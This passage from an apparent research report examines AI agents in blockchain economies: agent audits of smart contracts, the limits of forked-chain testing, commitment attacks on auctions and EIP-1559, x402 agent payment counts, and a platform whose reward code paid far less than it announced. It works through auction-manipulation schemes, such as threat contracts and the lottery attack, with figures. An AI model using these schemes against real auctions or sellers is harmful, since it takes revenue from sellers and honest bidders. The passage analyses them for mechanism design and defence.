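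AI agents also find flaws in economic logic harder to detect than simple coding errors. In tests by Peng and colleagues, nearly every agent detected the same six of the 22 real flaws, each a clear error in a single function. No agent detected another four, and five more were each detected by only one agent in eight. These nine typically involved interactions between several contracts or assumptions about which outside systems to trust. An audit by AI agents before launch is cheap and worthwhile, but a clean result is stronger evidence against coding errors than against flawed incentives.

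### Missing reactions on a forked chain

A fork copies everyone's balances but not their behaviour, so nobody else trades, liquidates a loan or withdraws a deposit unless the tester adds a program to do it. This matters most for incentive flaws, because the profit from exploiting them often depends on how others respond.

Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay constant. Suppose a pool has 1,000 tokens and $1,000, making the price $1, and ignore fees. An attacker borrows 250 tokens and sells them to the pool. With 1,250 tokens, the pool has to keep $800, so he receives $200 and the price falls to $0.64. He must later buy back 250 tokens to repay the loan, and the cost depends on what other people have done in the meantime:

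| What others do | Cost of buying back | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as on a fork | $200 | $0 |
| Panic and sell 250 tokens | $133 | +$67 |
| Buy 250 tokens as a bargain | $333 | −$133 |

An agent testing this trade on a fork would conclude that it earns nothing and discard it. On a live chain, the trade could earn a third of the sale price or lose two thirds of it. Eisenberg's short sale on Aave was a bet on how others would react, but a fork taken that morning would not have included the buyers who drove up CRV or the liquidators.

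An attack can also look more profitable on a fork than it would be on the live chain, because a fork has no rivals who could copy the pending transactions and carry out the attack first. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) argues that AI agents are themselves exposed to such rivals, because regularities in their behaviour make their trades predictable. *EVAGE* (2026) uses a team of agents to devise new ways of profiting from transaction order, but it also checks these methods on a local chain.

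EVMbench leaves out even more of the surrounding environment. OpenAI notes that the benchmark runs its exploit tasks on a clean local chain instead of a fork and replays transactions one after another, so it doesn't cover attacks that depend on precise timing.

A designer could restore some market reactions by adding simulated traders and liquidators to the fork. This would combine the real code with a responsive market, but the results would again depend on how the designer expects those participants to behave.

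### Contracts that commit a bidder in advance

An auction bidder on a blockchain can choose a bid, but she can also first deploy a contract that will bid for her under published conditions and that she cannot change afterwards. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this by drawing the game as a tree in which each branch is a possible action. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of her own branches before play begins. Two contracts with different code count as the same if they leave the same actions open.

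Giving up options can be an advantage because it makes threats believable. In an example from *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, one player has a coin and the other threatens to destroy both players unless she hands it over. She can safely keep the coin, since carrying out the threat would also hurt the player who made it. But if a contract will carry out the threat automatically, she is better off giving it up.

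A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player can commit to a strategy before the other acts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving one player a contract leads to the same outcome. If both players have contracts and the leader's contract can depend on the follower's, the leader can also punish the follower for committing to the wrong strategy.

A similar threat works in an auction. Suppose Ann values an item at 10, Bob values it at 6, and both know this. In a second-price auction they bid their values, and Ann wins, pays 6 and gains 4. But Bob can first deploy a contract that bids 0 for him if Ann pays him 3, and 9 if she doesn't.

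| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Ann refuses to pay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ann pays 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Ann pays 8, if Bob demands that instead | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Ann does better by paying 3 than by refusing, and the seller gets nothing. Bob could demand as much as 8. Ann would then be worse off than if contracts did not exist, but she would still do better by paying than by refusing.

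Without the contract, Ann would have little reason to believe Bob's threat, because he can never gain by bidding above his value. Strategy-proofness doesn't protect her or the seller, and it makes the threat safer for Bob, because he can count on Ann to bid 10 if she refuses, so his bid of 9 will not win. The numbers are almost the same in a first-price auction, where Ann would bid just over 6 without the contract and just over 9 if she refused. But the threat is riskier for Bob there, since he would have to pay 9 if Ann failed to outbid him.

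A simulation in which bidders can only choose bids could not produce this result, however many times the designer ran it. A learning bidder in Bob's place might try bidding 9, but it would earn no more than by bidding 6. If it settled on 9, the seller's revenue would rise to 9 instead of falling to zero. The failure appears only if Bob can publish a binding condition that Ann can read and respond to before the bidding.

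### A lottery in place of an auction

Bob's contract relies on a payment from Ann. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) found an attack that needs at least three bidders but no payment between them.

Suppose a seller has two identical items, and three bidders value an item at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the two highest bidders win and pay about 6 each. But the bidder who values an item at 10 can deploy a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bids as usual. If they agree, she gets one item, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second.

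| | Ordinary auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of bidder with value 6 | 0 | 3 on average |
| Gain of bidder with value 8 | 2 | 4 on average |
| Gain of bidder with value 10 | 4 | almost 10 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | almost 0 |

All three bidders gain, so each has a reason to join. But if the lowest value were 3 instead of 6, the bidder with a value of 8 would gain 5 in the ordinary auction and refuse a lottery worth only 4. This version of the scheme works only if the lowest value is more than half the middle one. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly between zero and some maximum, that happens half the time.

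In a larger auction, the leader can promise free items to bidders with high values, who would otherwise refuse to join the lottery. With n bidders, m items and k bidders who get one for free, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack works if

v_(n−k+1) / v_(n−m) < (n − k) / (n − m)

where v_1 is the lowest value and v_n the highest. The contracts also have to recognise one another. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) points out that this is easier than it sounds, because a contract doesn't need to understand another bidder's program. It only needs to check that the bidder has deployed the exact code it demands.

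Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that, in large auctions with evenly spread values, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by less than about 53%. This looks too strong, because if every value sits exactly at its average position, the left side of the inequality is (n − k + 1)/(n − m), slightly more than the right side, and the condition narrowly fails. The leader would have to know the actual values well and choose k to fit them.

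The same attack applies to EIP-1559, where it would replace competition through tips with a lottery. Every included transaction would still pay the base fee. The attack arises only when more users are willing to pay that fee than a full block can hold. Because EIP-1559 targets half-full blocks, this would mostly happen during surges in demand. Landis and Schwartzbach write that once users can make such commitments, the standard guarantees about honest bidding, honest block production and private deals arguably all fail.

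They present this as a theoretical weakness, and exploiting it faces several practical obstacles. Users would have to agree before the next block, which on Ethereum is seconds away. The model also gives each user one transaction, but a real user could enter the lottery from many accounts. That would reduce everyone else's chances and might make the ordinary auction more attractive again.

### Checking for commitments before launch

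*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* calls a game resilient if its equilibrium stays the same regardless of the order in which players deploy contracts. This is a sensible requirement for a mechanism, but it is hard to check. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a contract chooses a bid in response to each one its rival might commit to, there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, possible contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for games with two contracts in which everyone can see all earlier moves. For games with hidden moves, such as sealed-bid auctions, the problem is computationally hard even with one contract.

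The threat can also come from someone who isn't taking part. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies offers in which an outsider asks a player for a fee and, if the player declines, commits to paying that player for taking a particular action. The promised payment can hurt the player by changing how the other players respond.

Designers would not want to rule out all commitments even if they could. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that players can also use commitments to reach efficient outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. The locked deposits that prevented simulated bank runs also relied on binding promises.

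An AI agent that can write and deploy code could create any of these contracts, whereas the learning algorithms in the auction experiments could only submit bids. A designer could put several such agents on the same forked chain, let them deploy contracts and read one another's before bidding, and track the seller's revenue. The SCONE-bench agents had the tools to deploy contracts, but each worked alone, with no other agent to threaten or bargain with.

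## What agent economies in operation have shown

AI agents already spend money on public blockchains, and on at least one platform they earn credits for their reasoning. Modellers could use records of the payments to give their simulated agents real figures. On the credit platform, the rules that governed payment differed from the ones the operator had announced.

### How an x402 payment works

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web without an account, a card or a person's approval. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced it in May 2025 and named it after a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", that had long lain dormant. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study by the analytics firm TRM Labs, describes the steps.

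Suppose a weather service charges one cent per forecast. A program asks for a forecast, and the service replies with code 402 and the price. The program repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to move one cent from its wallet. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas fee. The program then gets its forecast. The crypto firm Galaxy notes that the facilitator never holds the money or controls the wallet's keys.

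Nearly all the money is USDC. A developer puts some into the agent's wallet as an allowance, and the agent buys what it needs for its task, such as fresh data, a security check on code or help from a more capable model.

### Counting payments and counting agents

The analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, by the end of September 2026 (Ishtiaque, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, 2026). More than 87% were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026). The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

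Hodge counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025 to early September 2026. But a simple script that pays through x402 leaves the same record on the blockchain as an AI agent. Hodge therefore removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. Payers passed the looser test if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who passed the looser test accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million, and those who passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000. These percentages measure money, so they can't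 be used to work out how many of the 198.9 million payments came from agents.

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports a far larger total because Bitquery, the data firm that published it, counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation. Shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) also use this authorisation, and one bridge contract accounted for 88% of the money.

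Bitquery classed about 13 million of August's 18.3 million payments as agent payments, mainly because they were tiny. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of those agent payments. On Base, one wallet paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, nearly three times a second. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent exactly one cent to a few dozen others, 5.7 million times in all. Without these patterns, about 2.2 million agent payments a month remained. If Chainalysis included the Base wallet's payments, they made up nearly a tenth of the 138.5 million.

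Two more totals come from the card company Visa and from a report by the firm Keyrock, which OpenZeppelin (2026) cites.

| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | x402 on Base, to September 2026 | 138.5 million | not given |
| Hodge | x402 on three chains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Keyrock | Agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
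| Visa | x402 after adjustments, since May 2025 | not given | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | All payments with this type of signature on five chains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Chainalysis's count is lower than Hodge's partly because it covers only one chain. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) puts the figure for all chains at more than 165 million, which is still well below Hodge's, so the two firms probably also recognise different facilitators. Keyrock must have counted something broader than Hodge did, since its dollar total is higher even though its count stops about four months earlier.

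Technical choices also affect payment counts. The USDC contract passes each call on to a second contract, so Bitquery would have counted every payment twice if it had not removed the duplicates. Some services settle a batch of purchases in one payment, so there are fewer payments than purchases.

### What these records can calibrate

These records are very useful for simulating a market for small digital services. Gas costs about a fifth of a typical agent payment on Base, according to Bitquery, and the median seller there collected $2.50 in August. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers sold anything in August, but 97% of those with at least 1,000 payments in July did.

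This turnover is much faster than in the simulated markets. Nine in ten of August's sellers on Base were new, so a reputation system like Agent Bazaar's, which uses a seller's last ten ratings, would have no ratings for most of them. Live trade also depends on an intermediary that the simulated markets lacked. Twenty wallets, all funded from one source, relayed nine in ten payments on Base, so a fault in one operator's system could stop most of the trade.

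Calibrating the agents' behaviour is harder. If a modeller treated August's 13 million agent payments as coming from independent buyers, the simulation would have about six times as much independent demand as Bitquery found outside the two repeating patterns. Filtering the data first with Hodge's tests creates a different problem, because the tests assume that a real agent varies what it pays. Simulated agents fitted to the payments that pass will therefore vary what they pay, whether or not real agents do. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that keep buying from one service.

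The records also omit the decisions that would be most useful to a modeller. If a program sees a price and doesn't buy, the blockchain records nothing, so the modeller cannot tell how demand responds to prices. The chain also doesn't record which model or prompt was behind a purchase. All these purchases were at posted prices, mostly of a few cents, so they don't show how the same agents would bid in an auction or whether they would withdraw their deposits in a run.

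So it makes sense to take the simulated market's conditions from payment records, and the agents' behaviour from direct tests of models with the prompts and tools owners are likely to use.

### The tenfold reward on AITRAP

AITRAP is a public platform, launched in October 2026, where 22 language-model agents earn credits by building on one another's reasoning. The platform records these credits in its own ledger, not on a blockchain. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) mainly covers the platform's first nine days, when the agents produced about 96,000 reasoning steps, most of them attached to an earlier step. Lei Zhenbing, the paper's first author, created and runs the platform.

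On 21 October AITRAP announced a "tenfold" reward for agents that continued a line of reasoning at a depth of four steps or more. The usual reward for deepening a line was 20 credits, so this implied 200. The actual bonus was 180 credits on top of the base reward, which is close to the announced amount, but the agent could earn it only under four conditions:

- It had not already extended the same step.
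- No other agent apart from the step's author had extended that step before.
- The step deepened an existing line of reasoning, was at depth four or more, and belonged to a different agent.
- The step was its author's first attempt to deepen the line from that point.

Even then, the agent received no bonus until another agent built on its contribution. Suppose Ann's agent writes a step at depth six and Bob's agent extends it. Bob's agent has met the conditions, but it gets the 180 credits only if another agent extends the step Bob's agent wrote.

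Lei and Lei inferred this delay from 354 cases that met all four conditions in the platform's largest problem. In 301 of them, no other agent had built on the new step, and none of these earned the bonus. Of the other 53, 36 earned it. Lei and Lei don't explain why the remaining 17 did not, and they leave the question to later work with direct access to the code, even though the first author runs the platform.

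Over all 354 cases, the bonus averaged about 18 credits, a tenth of the announced amount. The difference is large enough to change an agent's best choice. If another action paid 50 credits more than the base reward for extending a deep step, an agent would extend the step if it calculated with the announced bonus, but not if it used the average.

The conditions were meant to stop agents from collecting the bonus by extending their own work. But an agent that extended its own step first, even for a good reason, cancelled the bonus for everyone who came later.

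The platform's rules page was also out of date. On 21 October AITRAP raised the rewards for two kinds of step from 10 credits each to 40 and 50. Five days later the page still listed 10 for both.

### Three changes in two days

Lei and Lei also report that the four most active agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2% on 19 October to 49.4% on 25 October. The top ten still had at least 92%, so most of the share the top four lost went to the six agents ranked just below them, and the other twelve still had little.

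The new rewards were not the only change that could explain this. Late on 19 October AITRAP had revised its tax on credits, cutting the top rate from 98% to 75%. The update of 21 October then raised several rewards and replaced the rule by which some agents chose their next step. The old rule had made these agents favour deepening, so replacing it could have shifted the shares even if no agent responded to the rewards. Zhu and Chang found the same kind of fault in their hotel study, where the format of the offers changed along with the rules.

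The platform was also very new, so activity might have spread out anyway. Lei and Lei don't claim to know the cause. The two percentages are also hard to check because the paper's public archive lacks the snapshots from both dates.

In a simulation, the designer could run all eight combinations of the three changes from the same starting state. A live platform can't do that, but it could introduce the changes one at a time or try them first on randomly chosen problems.

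### Why simulating the announced rules would not have helped

A simulation of the tenfold reward before launch would have paid it for every deep extension, because that was the announced rule. No number of runs could have revealed that the platform would pay only one eligible case in ten, and neither could a theorem about the announced rule.

Running the platform's real code, as Gauntlet did with Compound's contracts, would have exposed the conditions to any agent that tested them. But language-model agents also act on what they read, so a simulation that describes the code accurately would not show how they respond to an inaccurate description. A better test would give the agents the published rules but pay them according to the real code. The designer could then see how far the agents' expectations differ from their payments, and whether the agents adjust.

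### How far public code solves the problem

On a blockchain, anyone can inspect a deployed contract and test it on a forked chain, and every payment has a public date. AITRAP's records are less complete. A step that later earned the bonus dates from about 40 hours before the announcement, but Lei and Lei could not establish whether the platform paid the bonus before or after the announcement, because their archive lacks the payment date, which Ethereum would have recorded.

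But publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone notices a gap. Compound's voters unanimously approved the code that overpaid its users.

Upgradeable contracts are also difficult for agents because the code can change after an agent has read it. They are rare, but the designer of an agent economy might well want one to fix a faulty reward. A timelock then gives agents time to react, if they check for pending changes.

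Some of the rules may not be in a contract. With x402, the chain records that the buyer paid for a forecast but not whether the forecast arrived or was any good. The data firm Dune describes another protocol in which a contract holds the buyer's money while a system outside the chain measures how much the buyer uses. The public can see the final payment but not the measurements behind it. If AITRAP moved to a blockchain, a contract could hold the tokens for the bonus, but a server would probably still have to determine what counts as a step of reasoning.

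The move to Ethereum could also make the bonus easier to exploit. AITRAP has 22 known participants, whereas on Ethereum one owner could write a step from one account, extend it from a second and again from a third. That would satisfy every condition Lei and Lei identified, including the delay.

Language-model agents may also rely on documentation without checking the code, especially if their owners put the documentation in the prompt. None of these studies measured how often agents check the code. A rules page that took its figures directly from the contract would avoid AITRAP's outdated reward figures, but it could still leave out the conditions for earning the rewards.
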